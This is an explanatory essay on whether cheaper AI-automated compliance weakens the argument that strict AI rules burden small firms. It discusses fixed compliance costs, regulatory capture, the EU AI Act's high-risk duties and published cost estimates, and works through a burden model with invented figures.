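# Does cheaper automated compliance change the politics of strict AI rules?

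## The small-firm objection, and the claim that automation answers it

The small-firm objection is the argument that lawmakers should reject or weaken a strict rule because small firms cannot bear its cost. Opponents of banking, privacy and environmental laws have all used it, and it is now a standard argument against regulating artificial intelligence. In the AI debate, the argument is usually that a large AI company can hire the lawyers and auditors that a new rule calls for but a start-up cannot, so a rule meant to restrain the large company ends up protecting it from competition.

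However, much compliance work consists of reading, writing, checking and filing, and AI systems can now do a good deal of that. Automated compliance is the use of AI to do compliance tasks that people would otherwise do. Some legal scholars expect it to greatly weaken the small-firm objection. Others suspect that the savings will go to the companies that own the AI.

### What a rule costs, and why size matters

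Compliance cost is what a firm spends to meet a rule and to show that it has met it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2014) divides this spending into parts in its guidance for officials who estimate it. Administrative cost comes from duties to provide information, including the duty to keep records ready for an inspector who may never ask for them. Substantive cost is the rest, which covers the staff time, equipment, materials and outside services that go into changing the product or the business.

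Suppose a ten-person firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and a new law obliges it to document the software and to keep it from discriminating. Writing the technical file is an administrative cost. Collecting better data and rebuilding the model, because the old one marked down older applicants, is a substantive cost. (The OECD also counts what government spends on administering and enforcing the rule. The small-firm objection leaves that out, since firms do not pay it directly.)

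Some of these costs grow with the firm and some hardly move. A fixed compliance cost is one that is about the same whatever the firm's size. The law professor C. Steven Bradford, in *Does Size Matter?* (2004), illustrates it with an imaginary Federal Footwear Agency that orders shoemakers to limit how high basketball shoes let players jump, so that fewer get hurt on landing. Every shoemaker has to find out what the order means and redesign its shoe, and that costs the same for a thousand pairs as for a million. The extra material does depend on the number of pairs. So:

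total cost = FC + f(size)

average cost per unit of size = FC/size + f(size)/size

Here FC is the fixed cost and f(size) is the part that varies with size. As the firm grows, FC/size shrinks towards zero. For example, a hypothetical fixed cost of $200,000 is 10% of revenue for a firm that sells $2 million a year and 0.01% for a firm that sells $2 billion.

That arithmetic is the core of the small-firm objection, though it does not hold for every rule. Bradford mentions the Robinson-Patman Act, an American law against price discrimination, which did more harm to large grocery chains than to small ones. Small firms can also sometimes reduce their compliance costs by buying from a specialist. Small American employers bought standardized pension plans from specialists, who spread the cost of designing a plan over all their clients. But the price was usually the same whether the client had 50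 employees or 100, so the employer's cost was lower but still fixed. An AI compliance service sold at a flat fee would also leave small firms with a lower but fixed cost.

### Why a large firm might welcome the rule

If a rule burdens small firms more than large ones, a large firm may not mind it much and may even want it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it designed and run for its own benefit, not to protect the public as was commonly believed. He saw keeping newcomers out as one of the most valuable ways the state can use its power to coerce on an industry's behalf. A cash subsidy is less attractive, he argued, because it draws in new firms that then share it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not approved a new trunk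 airline since its creation in 1938.

The usual name for this is regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by a regulated industry to serve its own interests. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. An essay on ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has a milder reading, summarized in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that a rule can do good on balance and still damage competition. American drug companies have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and large established firms can afford this far more easily than small innovators. On this reading, a rule that helps incumbents is not necessarily a bad rule.

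Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained how an incumbent can gain by raising its competitors' costs. In predatory pricing, a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, then hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, because the rivals cut output and the market price rises. It profits provided that the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), they listed lobbying legislatures and agencies among the ways to raise rivals' costs.

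With fixed costs, the firm may not even need a cost advantage. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can gain from a fixed cost that falls equally on itself and a competitor, if the cost drives the competitor out. In a textbook market, two identical firms would each earn 16 before fixed costs, and one firm alone would earn 36. With a fixed cost of 10, each of the two firms makes 6. If regulation raises the fixed cost to 16, each would make nothing, so one leaves and the other makes 36 − 16 = 20, more than three times its earlier profit.

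These models establish a motive, but we would need evidence about a particular AI company to know whether it supports a particular rule for that reason.

### Why lawmakers exempt small firms

Lawmakers have long accepted a version of the objection. In the *Regulatory Flexibility Act* (1980), Congress found that uniform federal requirements had imposed disproportionate legal, accounting and consulting costs on small businesses, and that unnecessary regulation keeps new firms out of many industries. The Act therefore requires agencies to consider easier terms for small firms, such as longer timetables, simpler reports or exemptions.

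The case for exempting small firms is economic as well as political. Bradford observes that a rule's benefits tend to grow in proportion to the size of the firm it covers, while part of its cost, FC, is fixed. If b is the benefit and c the variable cost per unit of size, the rule's benefits exceed its costs only for firms larger than FC/(b − c). Bradford adds that the case is less clear after counting the cost of running the exemption itself. Kaplow (2019) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that exempt firms may also cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because harmful activity moves to them.

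Under the formula, if AI cuts the fixed cost by nine tenths and nothing else changes, the break-even size also falls by nine tenths. Cheaper compliance would then weaken both the case for exempting small firms and the case against the rule.

### A claim about burden and a political argument

People use the small-firm objection in two ways that are easily confused. One is as a factual claim that a given rule costs small firms more in proportion to their size, and enough more that some will close or never open. This can be tested, and the evidence is less clear-cut than the arithmetic suggests. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance tasks, using data on about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.34% on the narrowest measure. The share rose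 with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. Mid-sized firms spent a share 47% greater than the smallest firms did, and 18% greater than the largest.

Exemptions seem to explain the low figure for the smallest firms, and specialist compliance staff seem to explain the decline among the largest. So American regulation in general does not burden the smallest firms most. But the study covers only existing firms, and it does not separate out the one-time cost of setting up a compliance system or count work that firms send to outside lawyers and accountants. Those costs would probably burden start-ups most.

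As a political argument, the objection is useful to anyone who wants votes against a rule, including people with no small firm in mind. Bradford cites survey evidence that the public favours lighter rules for small business, and Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than their share of the market would suggest. In 1959, for example, the American government gave the smallest oil refiners import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest 3.8%. A large company that dislikes a rule because of its own costs therefore has good reason to talk about start-ups instead.

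Offering small firms an exemption is one way to test whether someone objects to a rule because of the burden on those firms. An exemption should largely satisfy a person with that concern, so anyone who still objects just as strongly has another reason, perhaps a good one. The test is imperfect because a rule can affect exempt firms indirectly. For example, a start-up that builds its product on a large company's model will suffer if the rule makes that model more expensive or delays its release.

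### What counts as a strict AI rule

Strict AI rules vary in what they require. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to manage risks, keep records and write detailed technical documentation. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Other proposals would go further by requiring safety testing or giving government the power to block a model.

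Different duties impose different kinds of costs. A documentation duty creates mostly administrative costs, but a government order that holds back a model costs its developer months of sales, which better paperwork software does not recover.

### Two predictions

Optimists predict that cheap AI compliance will remove the objection. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, the law professor Paul Ohm (2025) expects the cost of compliance work to fall so close to zero that start-ups will be able to afford it as easily as giants, though his definition of "burden" excludes any changes a rule forces on the product or the business. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect more of the cost to remain but still think automation will ease the conflict between safety and innovation. Most compliance spending goes on people, which supports the optimists' case. Trebbi and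 colleagues cite industry surveys that put labour at 93.9% of compliance costs in American finance and 68.4% in manufacturing. Finance also has an established market for RegTech, technology that helps firms comply with regulation.

The pessimistic prediction is that even if AI can do the compliance work, who owns it could leave small firms at a disadvantage. Ohm remarks that the companies AI rules cover are also the ones best placed to use AI to reduce their compliance burden. Their smaller competitors may have to rent a compliance tool, possibly from one of those same companies. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves warn that if only a few vendors sell such tools, high prices could leave the benefits with the richer firms. That would come close to the case Salop and Scheffman described, in which a standard costs the dominant firm almost nothing and its rivals a good deal. Small firms could then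 pay less for compliance than they do now and still be at a greater disadvantage, if the large firms' costs fell further.

Taking the questions in order can help someone judge a particular AI rule. The first is what the rule requires, since AI can do some of those tasks and not others. The second is what the remaining cost means for a small firm and for a large one. That estimate needs checking against what happened under earlier rules, and three are especially useful: the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American bank regulation in 2010; the Basel standards on bank capital, which let some banks use their own risk models; and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The next questions are who owns the compliance tools, what their price is, and whether their output would satisfy a regulator. There is little point in drafting thresholds and other protections for small firms, or in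 asking which of the rule's opponents would change their minds, until these questions have been worked through.

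## List what the rule requires, and mark what AI can do

A strict AI rule is a bundle of separate jobs, and AI is good at some of them and no use for others. The first step is to take the bundle apart. Go through the text and write down every duty: what somebody has to do, who has to do it, how often, and what a regulator would accept as proof. Then ask of each duty:

- Can somebody do the whole task at a computer?
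- Does the rule call for a human being, an outside body or a fixed period of time?
- Would two competent people agree on whether a firm has met the standard?
- Does the task end in a document or in a changed product?

Agreement on the standard affects what software can do. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues, 2026) argues that software can apply a rule directly where the requirement is precise and measurable and has a definite answer. The American company Symbium, for example, has turned parts of California's permit rules into software that handles applications for home solar panels. A duty to keep a product's remaining risks "acceptable" is much harder to encode.

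### Ohm's case that compliance will cost almost nothing

In September 2025, Ohm forecast near-zero compliance costs, based partly on how AI helps with lawyers' work. He argues that most compliance work is simple legal work, closer to reviewing a routine contract than to giving strategic advice. (Several American law schools teach compliance in one-year degrees, while a lawyer's degree takes three years.) AI already helps with harder legal work: in randomized experiments, law students who used AI tools worked faster and did better work on most tasks. Ohm concludes that AI should help even more with compliance.

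Ohm then goes through the EU's AI Act, which critics have called crippling. The Act is as long as a novel, and a team of lawyers might need weeks to work out how its requirements fit together, while a language model can summarize it in seconds. Much of what the Act requires is documents, dataset summaries, staff training and some code, all of which AI can produce. Ohm concludes that AI can automate every supposedly burdensome duty in the Act "partially or entirely". Much depends on how many duties AI can only partially automate, and he concedes that cybersecurity, for example, still needs human experts.

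His other example comes from a trial court in Hamburg. German copyright law lets people copy online images for data mining unless the owner has reserved the rights in a "machine readable" way. Photographers sued LAION, a nonprofit whose list of billions of image addresses helped to train image generators, citing terms of service that forbade such copying but were written in ordinary prose. The court accepted that ordinary prose can count as machine readable, because language models can now read it. Ohm sees this as a once tedious legal check becoming automatic. But the court's reasoning also gave the scraper a new duty to read the terms, so cheaper compliance can increase how much compliance the law requires.

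Ohm's definition of a burden limits his argument. It covers reading the rules, assessing risk, coordinating people and writing reports, even where that takes judgment, but not changing the product or the business. If a city bans facial recognition, the police have to dismantle their system and find other ways to investigate, and Ohm counts neither as a burden. For the ten-person firm with the hiring software, he would count the technical file but not the rebuilt model. "Compliance zero" is therefore roughly a forecast about administrative cost. A small firm can accept that forecast and still object that it cannot afford the rebuild.

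Ohm also responds to people who think AI makes too many mistakes for this work. If AI cannot manage even simple compliance tasks, he says, that is a strong reason to regulate it. That may be so, but firms would then still have to pay people to meet the strict rules.

### Tasks that AI cannot take over

O'Keefe and Frazier say they disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI in general, and both expect more of the cost to remain than Ohm does. In their January 2026 paper they also worry about timing, since a forecast that compliance will soon be nearly free does not help a firm that has to comply this year. They therefore propose an automatability trigger, a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do most of the compliance work below a set price.

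Their forecast is about AI agents, which can do a growing range of tasks on a computer. Many of the duties in proposed safety rules are tasks of this kind. AI can search another model for flaws, run safety tests on it, watch for security incidents and help explain how the model reaches its decisions. Agents could also follow changes in the law, turn legal requirements into internal procedures, file transparency reports, train staff and correspond with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier call this list tentative and are equally interested in what it leaves out.

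Physical work is one such gap. An AI agent cannot guard a data centre, and although software can draft the certificates for a nuclear plant's steel, somebody still has to test it. Physical requirements can be expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality rules raise the price of concrete for nuclear plants by 23% and of steel by 41%.

Other duties require people. In human red-teaming, people write prompts to provoke a model into dangerous or unwanted behaviour. A rule that requires this will need human testers, however good AI becomes at finding flaws. Ohm gives similar examples: scrutiny by a company's board, review by an oversight committee, and consultation with users or the public. AI can brief the directors and sort the public's comments, but the directors still have to meet. This limit comes more from the wording of the rule than from the technology. A law that required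 only "adversarial testing" would let a firm automate most of it. Before recommending that wording, a lawmaker should ask whether human attention was the purpose of the duty.

AI cannot shorten a required waiting period either. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a six-month "adaptation buffer", during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models (the files that would let others run them). AI can speed up the work done during those months, but the developer must still wait all six.

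Vague rules are a less obvious problem. Ohm accepts that a language model cannot by itself fix a law that is ambiguous or contradicts itself. The EU's AI Act sets broad requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards that are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, acknowledges that this delay, together with slow preparations by national authorities, made compliance more burdensome than expected. A firm that does not know what a regulator will accept has to pay for legal opinions or do more than it needs to. AI can supply the opinion cheaply, but the regulator does not have to follow it.

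Compliance also has an opportunity cost, the return a firm gives up when it takes money and people away from their best use. If a start-up's two best engineers spend three months on a compliance project, the firm loses whatever they would have built. O'Keefe and Frazier think such losses may exceed the direct costs in the long run, because lost growth compounds. Automation reduces this loss to the extent that it frees the engineers' time.

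### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Under the Act, the ten-person firm is a provider of a high-risk system. Exam scoring, credit scoring and some medical and infrastructure systems are also high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The firm has some time to prepare, because the rules for standalone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*).

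The table rates seven of the firm's main duties. The ratings are judgments based on each duty's wording and the limits described above, not test results.

| Duty | What the Act requires | How much AI can do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A file that describes the system's purpose, design, data and testing, complete before sale and up to date afterwards | Most | The work is mainly drafting from records the firm already has. People must supply facts that nobody wrote down and check the result. |
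| Data governance (Article 10) | Training and test data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, with checks for bias | Part | AI can find gaps and errors. It cannot always obtain the missing data, and "representative" calls for judgment. |
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records of events while the system runs | Most | This is ordinary software, which AI can write and which then runs by itself. |
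| Risk management (Article 9) | A continuing process of finding risks, testing and reducing them | Part | AI can suggest risks and run tests. People decide which remaining risks are acceptable, and repairs may be expensive. |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | None of the oversight, though AI can help build the controls | The rule exists to put a person in charge. |
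| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | A check before sale that the system meets the requirements, by the provider or an outside body | Part | AI can assemble the evidence. The provider still has to take legal responsibility, and an outside body charges a fee. |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | A report to the authorities after a serious incident, normally within 15 days | Part | AI can watch the logs and draft the report. Finding the cause may require facts that only customers hold. |

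Ohm's argument fits the documentation duty best. The European Commission's *Annex IV* begins its list of contents with the system's intended purpose, its version and how it interacts with other hardware and software. A firm that keeps good records already has most of this on file. The work is still considerable. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has written a guide of more than fifty pages on technical documentation alone.

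The 2026 amendments ease this duty for small firms, which may describe their systems on a simplified form that outside assessors have to accept (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Small firms may also meet parts of the duty to run a quality management system in a simpler way. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only bought time. A simpler form and an AI that fills in forms reduce the same cost, so a small firm cannot add the two savings together.

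AI can do only part of the data governance work when a firm needs data it does not have. Suppose a firm suspects that its model marks down disabled applicants. To check, it needs to know which applicants are disabled, and European law gives health data special protection. The amended Act allows the firm to use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be sufficient. The firm has to restrict access, delete the data once it has corrected the bias, and record why the processing was necessary. AI can run the comparison and write the record, but it cannot persuade applicants to disclose a disability or decide how large a difference in scores is too large.

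A logging function changes the product, so it is a substantive cost rather than an administrative one, and Ohm's definition of burden would leave it out. Yet AI can write most of it. Ohm's forecast is therefore too narrow in one respect, because when the product is software, AI can reduce some of the cost of changing it as well as the cost of describing it.

Much of the cost of human oversight falls on the employer who buys the software. The seller can build a screen with a button that overrides the ranking, and AI can help with the code. But the employer has to pay someone with enough time and training to use the button, and an estimate that covers only the seller's costs will miss this.

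Conformity assessment depends on the type of product. Makers of hiring software assess themselves, so their cost is mostly that of producing the evidence behind their declaration. Makers of some other systems, including certain products that already need safety certificates, have to use an outside body. AI may shorten their preparation, but they still have to pay the fee and wait for the assessment.

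### How well AI does the work

A task that AI can do in principle may still need so much checking that automating it saves nothing. Ohm's direct evidence comes from studies of general legal work, involving law students, bar exams and law school exams. Newer models outperform the ones in those studies, so the results probably understate what AI can do with a compliance document today. But exams have marking schemes, while a firm's technical file depends on facts about one system, some of which may be missing or wrong.

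Evidence from companies is thinner. Ohm cites 2025 reports that Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, but these describe a plan and don't show how many of the automated assessments were right. O'Keefe and Frazier note that compliance professionals report benefits from AI tools and that many vendors claim to automate the core of the work, but warn that the vendors are trying to attract customers. Chaudhri and colleagues report that recent language models extract duties and exceptions from legal texts much more reliably than earlier ones, which needed extensive checking by experts.

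Besides understanding the law, somebody has to find out whether a particular system obeys it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) divides the job between an "Inspector" program, which examines the system and reports violations, and a "Mechanic" program, which repairs them, for example by filtering a dataset, retraining a model or amending the documentation. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violations.

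Existing tools cover only part of this. Some use language models to read technical documents or logs, and others run tests on a model or a dataset. Marino and Lane want an Inspector that examines everything together. The gap matters because an AI that reads only the documentation can't check the system itself, and a biased system can have well-written documentation.

Marino and Lane also want a benchmark of complete AI systems, with their data, code, models and records, that human experts have labeled in advance as compliant or non-compliant. Few such datasets exist, and those that do only test language models in the Inspector's role. So nobody yet has a good measure of how often an automated process turns a non-compliant system into a compliant one. If an automated tool wrongly reports a violation, the firm makes an unnecessary repair, but if it misses one, the firm may face a penalty and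 other people may come to harm.

Some requirements may be beyond any method, human or automated. Marino and Lane cite critics who consider data quality, human oversight, explainability and security unsolved problems in computer science, and others who doubt that anyone can demonstrate a language model's compliance at all. They still expect compliance to become automated. Modern AI systems may combine dozens of models and change constantly, so a human assessment can be out of date by the time it is finished. If so, automation might matter most for continuing duties, such as monitoring and keeping the file current.

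### What the rule would cost

Once the duties are listed, their cost has to be estimated, and published estimates vary widely. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the requirements for high-risk systems at 4 to 5% of investment in those systems and the cost of verification at another 2 to 5%, or 6 to 10% in total. These percentages apply only to high-risk systems, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) gives an estimate that such systems make up 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market.

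Marino and Lane cite higher estimates of up to 17% of the total expense of an AI system, and up to €400,000 for some types of system. Mills attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. These figures measure different things. For a hypothetical system that costs €200,000 to build, the Commission's percentages come to between €12,000 and €20,000, and 17% comes to €34,000. The €400,000 figure would be twice the cost of building the system. It makes more sense for a much larger product, or for a firm that has to set up a quality management system from scratch, and most of that setup would be a one-time expense.

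The percentages depend on how much of the work a firm would do without the law, since a careful company already tests its software and keeps records. The Commission's calculation also predates the language models that might now do the work and the delays that made the burden heavier than lawmakers expected.

A fine is a penalty for breaking the rule, not a cost of complying with it, though some opponents of the Act count fines as well. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, stresses that fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, even if AI brings in only a small part of its revenue. Her example is Microsoft, which has $281.7 billion in annual revenue and a projected $13 billion from AI. The threat of a large fine can still raise compliance costs indirectly, because a nervous firm will pay for extra checks.

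*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) compares official estimates of the hours needed to comply with three rules against estimates from three chatbots, each asked to act as a compliance officer. Two of the rules are California privacy rules. One requires businesses to write risk assessments when they handle personal data in risky ways, and the other lets consumers opt out when software makes important decisions about them. The third, a proposed federal rule, would have required companies with the largest models or computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets.

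| Hours per company | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| California opt-out from automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting rule, first year | 333 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that governments may systematically underestimate the burden. The table supports him best on the later years, where all three chatbots exceed the official figure for risk assessments. The first-year figures are less convincing, since ChatGPT's range starts below the official estimate for both California rules and its figure for the federal rule is lower too. Nobody has compared the chatbots' answers with the hours that companies spent. The three chatbots' estimates are also not independent,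 because the chatbots were trained on much of the same text. Rinehart himself calls all the estimates "heroic". The results also bear on automated compliance, though he did not set out to test it. When the three chatbots took on the role of a compliance officer for the same federal rule, the highest estimate of the work was four times the lowest.

The official figures are uncertain too. California's economists estimated 120 hours after talking to people in the industry, and priced each hour at $56.40, the simple average of the wages of an office worker, a compliance officer and a lawyer. This assumes that each does a third of the work. At that rate a risk assessment costs $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would have to hire outsiders, and at $148 an hour, a market rate he found for cybersecurity consultants, the same hours cost $17,760. The federal figure of 333 hours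 comes from dividing a total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies, but the agency expected "between zero and 15" companies to report. If only five did, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each. Official estimates can be too high as well as too low. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

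California's estimate is still the most useful of these because it divides the cost by task. In the first year, cybersecurity audits account for $2.0 billion, the opt-out for $835 million, general updates for $369 million and risk assessments for $207 million, for a total of about $3.4 billion. Risk assessments are the closest to pure paperwork, but they are only 6% of the total. If AI removed nine tenths of their cost and nothing else, the first-year bill would fall by about 5%. If it also halved the cost of the audits and the opt-out, the bill would fall by nearly half. Most of the possible saving under these rules is therefore in auditing and programming, and an estimate based only on how well AI writes reports would miss it.

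## Work out the burden on small and large firms, before and after automation

The duties and their costs add up to a yearly bill. To judge the small-firm objection, compare that bill with the revenue of a small firm and of a large one, then do the sum again on the assumption that AI does part of the work. Before automation, the burden on a firm is:

burden = F / R

F is the firm's yearly fixed compliance cost and R is its yearly revenue. This is Bradford's FC/size, with revenue as the measure of size. After automation, it becomes:

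burden = ((1 − a)F + p) / R

Here a is the share of F that AI removes, from 0 to 1, and p is what the firm pays each year for the compliance tool. The term (1 − a)F covers the work people still do and the fees outsiders still charge.

The share a, calculated from the list of duties, is the fraction of compliance spending that AI saves, not the fraction of tasks it automates. Suppose a firm spends $200,000 a year on documents and records, $150,000 on testing and monitoring, and $50,000 on an outside assessor. If AI removes 90% of the first cost, 80% of the second and none of the third, it saves $300,000 out of $400,000, so a is 0.75. If the assessor charged $200,000 of the $400,000, a could not exceed 0.5, however good the AI was. The savings should be net of what the firm pays people to check the AI's work.

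The price p should include installation and training as well as the subscription. A firm that spends $900,000 on setting up a compliance system and uses it for three years can count $300,000 a year in F, but a new firm has to find the whole sum before it sells anything. The formula doesn't work for a start-up with no revenue, because R is zero. Its compliance cost can instead be compared with the money it has raised. For example, $400,000 is a fifth of a $2 million investment.

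The formula leaves out variable costs, which grow with firm size. If they take the same share of revenue, v, at every firm, both burdens rise by v. For now, we assume v is zero.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A rule costs every firm $400,000 a year. Before automation, that is 8% of revenue for a small firm with revenue of $5 million and 0.08% for a large firm with revenue of $500 million.

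In Case 1, vendors compete and the tool is cheap. It automates three quarters of the work (a = 0.75) and costs each firm $20,000 a year. Each firm still spends $100,000 on the remaining work, for a total of $120,000.

In Case 2 the tool does the same work, but the small firm must pay $280,000 a year for it, while the large firm runs its own tool at almost no extra cost. The small firm therefore spends $380,000 in total and the large firm $100,000.

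| | Small firm | Large firm | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 8% | 0.08% | 7.92 | 100 to 1 |
| Case 1: cheap tool for both | 2.4% | 0.024% | 2.38 | 100 to 1 |
| Case 2: costly tool for the small firm | 7.6% | 0.02% | 7.58 | 380 to 1 |

The ratio stays at 100 in Case 1 because both firms still pay the same number of dollars and one is a hundred times larger. A tool sold at a flat price cannot change that. In Case 2 the small firm also pays 3.8 times as many dollars as the large one, so the ratio is 100 × 3.8 = 380.

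### Percentage points or the ratio

Percentage points matter for whether a firm survives or enters the market, because the firm has to pay for compliance out of its profit margin. If the small firm earns 10% of revenue before compliance costs, it makes $500,000 a year and spends $400,000 of that on compliance before automation, or $120,000 in Case 1. At the same margin, a new firm needs revenue of $4 million to cover compliance before automation, $1.2 million in Case 1 and $3.8 million in Case 2. A cheap tool would therefore let many firms enter that the rule now keeps out, while an expensive one would let in hardly any.

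Ohm's prediction that start-ups will be able to afford compliance as easily as giants is therefore about the gap between their burdens in percentage points. It can come close to true even if a start-up's burden stays 100 times a giant's.

The ratio matters for relative advantage, but it doesn't show how large the burden is. It would still be 100 to 1 if the rule cost each firm $500 a year, and no firm would close over that. In Case 2 the ratio rises to 380 to 1, but the large firm saves only 0.06% of its revenue, too little to let it undercut its rival by much.

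The advantage is more likely to show when the firms decide what to launch next. Suppose the rule's cost applies to each product, and both firms are considering a new one that would bring in $2 million a year at a 10% margin, or $200,000 in profit before compliance. Without automation, neither firm launches it. In Case 1, compliance costs each firm $120,000 and both can launch. In Case 2, the large firm pays $100,000 and launches, but the small firm would have to pay 3.8 times as much, $380,000, and does not. Automation then opens the market only to the large firm. The firms' total revenue doesn't affect these decisions, because each firm compares its compliance cost with the profit from this product.

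So Case 2 leaves the small firm slightly better off than before, but it also leaves the large firm with opportunities that the small firm lacks. Reporting only the fall from 8% to 7.6%, or only the rise from 100 to 380, omits half of the result.

### What happens if the guesses are wrong

Nobody knows a or p with much confidence for a rule that has not taken effect. The table shows the small firm's burden for several values of each, compared with 8% without a tool.

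| Share automated (a) | Tool costs $20,000 | Tool costs $100,000 | Tool costs $280,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 4.4% | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 8.0% | 11.6% |

A tool saves money only if its price p is less than a × F, the share of the compliance cost it automates times that cost. With a at 0.75, the small firm saves money at any price below $300,000. If it signs a contract at $280,000 and the tool automates only half of the cost, the firm pays $480,000, more than it would without the tool. A firm that knew this in advance would not buy the tool, and its burden would stay at 8%, but it may find out only after a year of checking the tool's work.

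When the tool is cheap, the most important number is a, the share of the work AI can do. Each tenth of a is worth $40,000, so guessing 0.9 when the true value is 0.5 understates the firm's burden by $160,000 a year, eight times the price of the tool. Halving the price would save the firm only $10,000. When the tool is expensive, the price matters more, and even an excellent tool leaves most of the burden in place. An estimate of a is therefore little help in judging affordability without the tool's price.

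These mistakes hardly affect the large firm. Even the worst figure in the table, 11.6%, would be 0.116% of its revenue.

The two firms may also have different values of a. A large firm is more likely to keep records that software can read, whereas at a small firm the founder may remember some of the facts without having written them down. If the same $20,000 tool automates 75% of the cost at the large firm and 50% at the small one, the burdens are 0.024% and 4.4%, a ratio of 183 to 1.

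### Are compliance costs really fixed?

Everything so far assumes that the small and large firms face the same $400,000 bill. The best evidence on whether real compliance costs are fixed in this way is Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's study of American employers, which already cast doubt on whether the smallest firms bear the heaviest burden.

Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance through people's jobs, using O\*NET, a public database that describes each occupation in short task statements. They searched 19,636 statements for words connected with regulation and removed false matches, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer programming. They scored the remaining 829 by how closely each concerned regulation, then estimated how much of each occupation's work is compliance. The highest share was 34.3%, for compliance officers, who also do other work.

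They then combined these figures with government data on the jobs and wages at each workplace. A hypothetical firm might have one compliance officer on $80,000 and nineteen other workers on $40,000 each who do no compliance work. The officer's compliance work would cost $27,440, or 3.3% of the firm's $840,000 wage bill. Real firms spent an average of 1.34% of their wage bills on compliance, or 3.33% on a broader measure that includes tax compliance. Some firms spent nothing, and a few spent more than 10%.

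The measure seems to follow changes in the law. It rose among credit card issuers after a 2009 Act restricted their fees. It fell in oil and gas after Congress relaxed environmental rules in 2005, and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill led to new ones.

The share spent on compliance was about 1.1% at firms with one or two workers, peaked at 1.67% at around 500 workers, and was about 1.4% at the largest firms. If compliance costs were wholly fixed, a firm with 5,000 workers would spend about a thousandth of the share that a firm with five does. Trebbi and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they compared firms within the same industry and state, and when they followed the same firm over time, though it was weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

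The decline above 500 workers fits the growing use of specialists, whose share of compliance spending nearly triples between firms of 50 workers and firms of 5,000. The rise below 500 could have come from exemptions or from inspectors who leave small firms alone. Trebbi and colleagues tested which compliance tasks responded to changes in each agency's rules and which responded to changes in its enforcement staff. Tasks that respond to the rules accounted for 0.55 of the 0.57-point gap between the smallest firms and those with around 500 workers, so small firms spend less mainly because fewer rules apply to them.

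Because of that finding, the study does not show that a small firm could cheaply meet a new AI rule with no exemption. For that kind of rule, the formula with a full F is the better guide. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which paperwork and tax compliance cost the smallest firms about twice as large a share of turnover as they cost the largest firms.

Trebbi and colleagues left out payments to outside lawyers and accountants. They think this matters little, because industry surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. But those are averages for whole industries, and a ten-person firm with no lawyer on its staff is likely to depend on outsiders far more. The method also assumes that people in the same occupation do about the same amount of compliance work wherever they work. Trebbi and colleagues checked this against 14 million job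 advertisements and found that middle-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills within an occupation. The advertisements are a good check on the work of employees, but a weaker check on compliance work that owners do themselves, because firms don't advertise for it.

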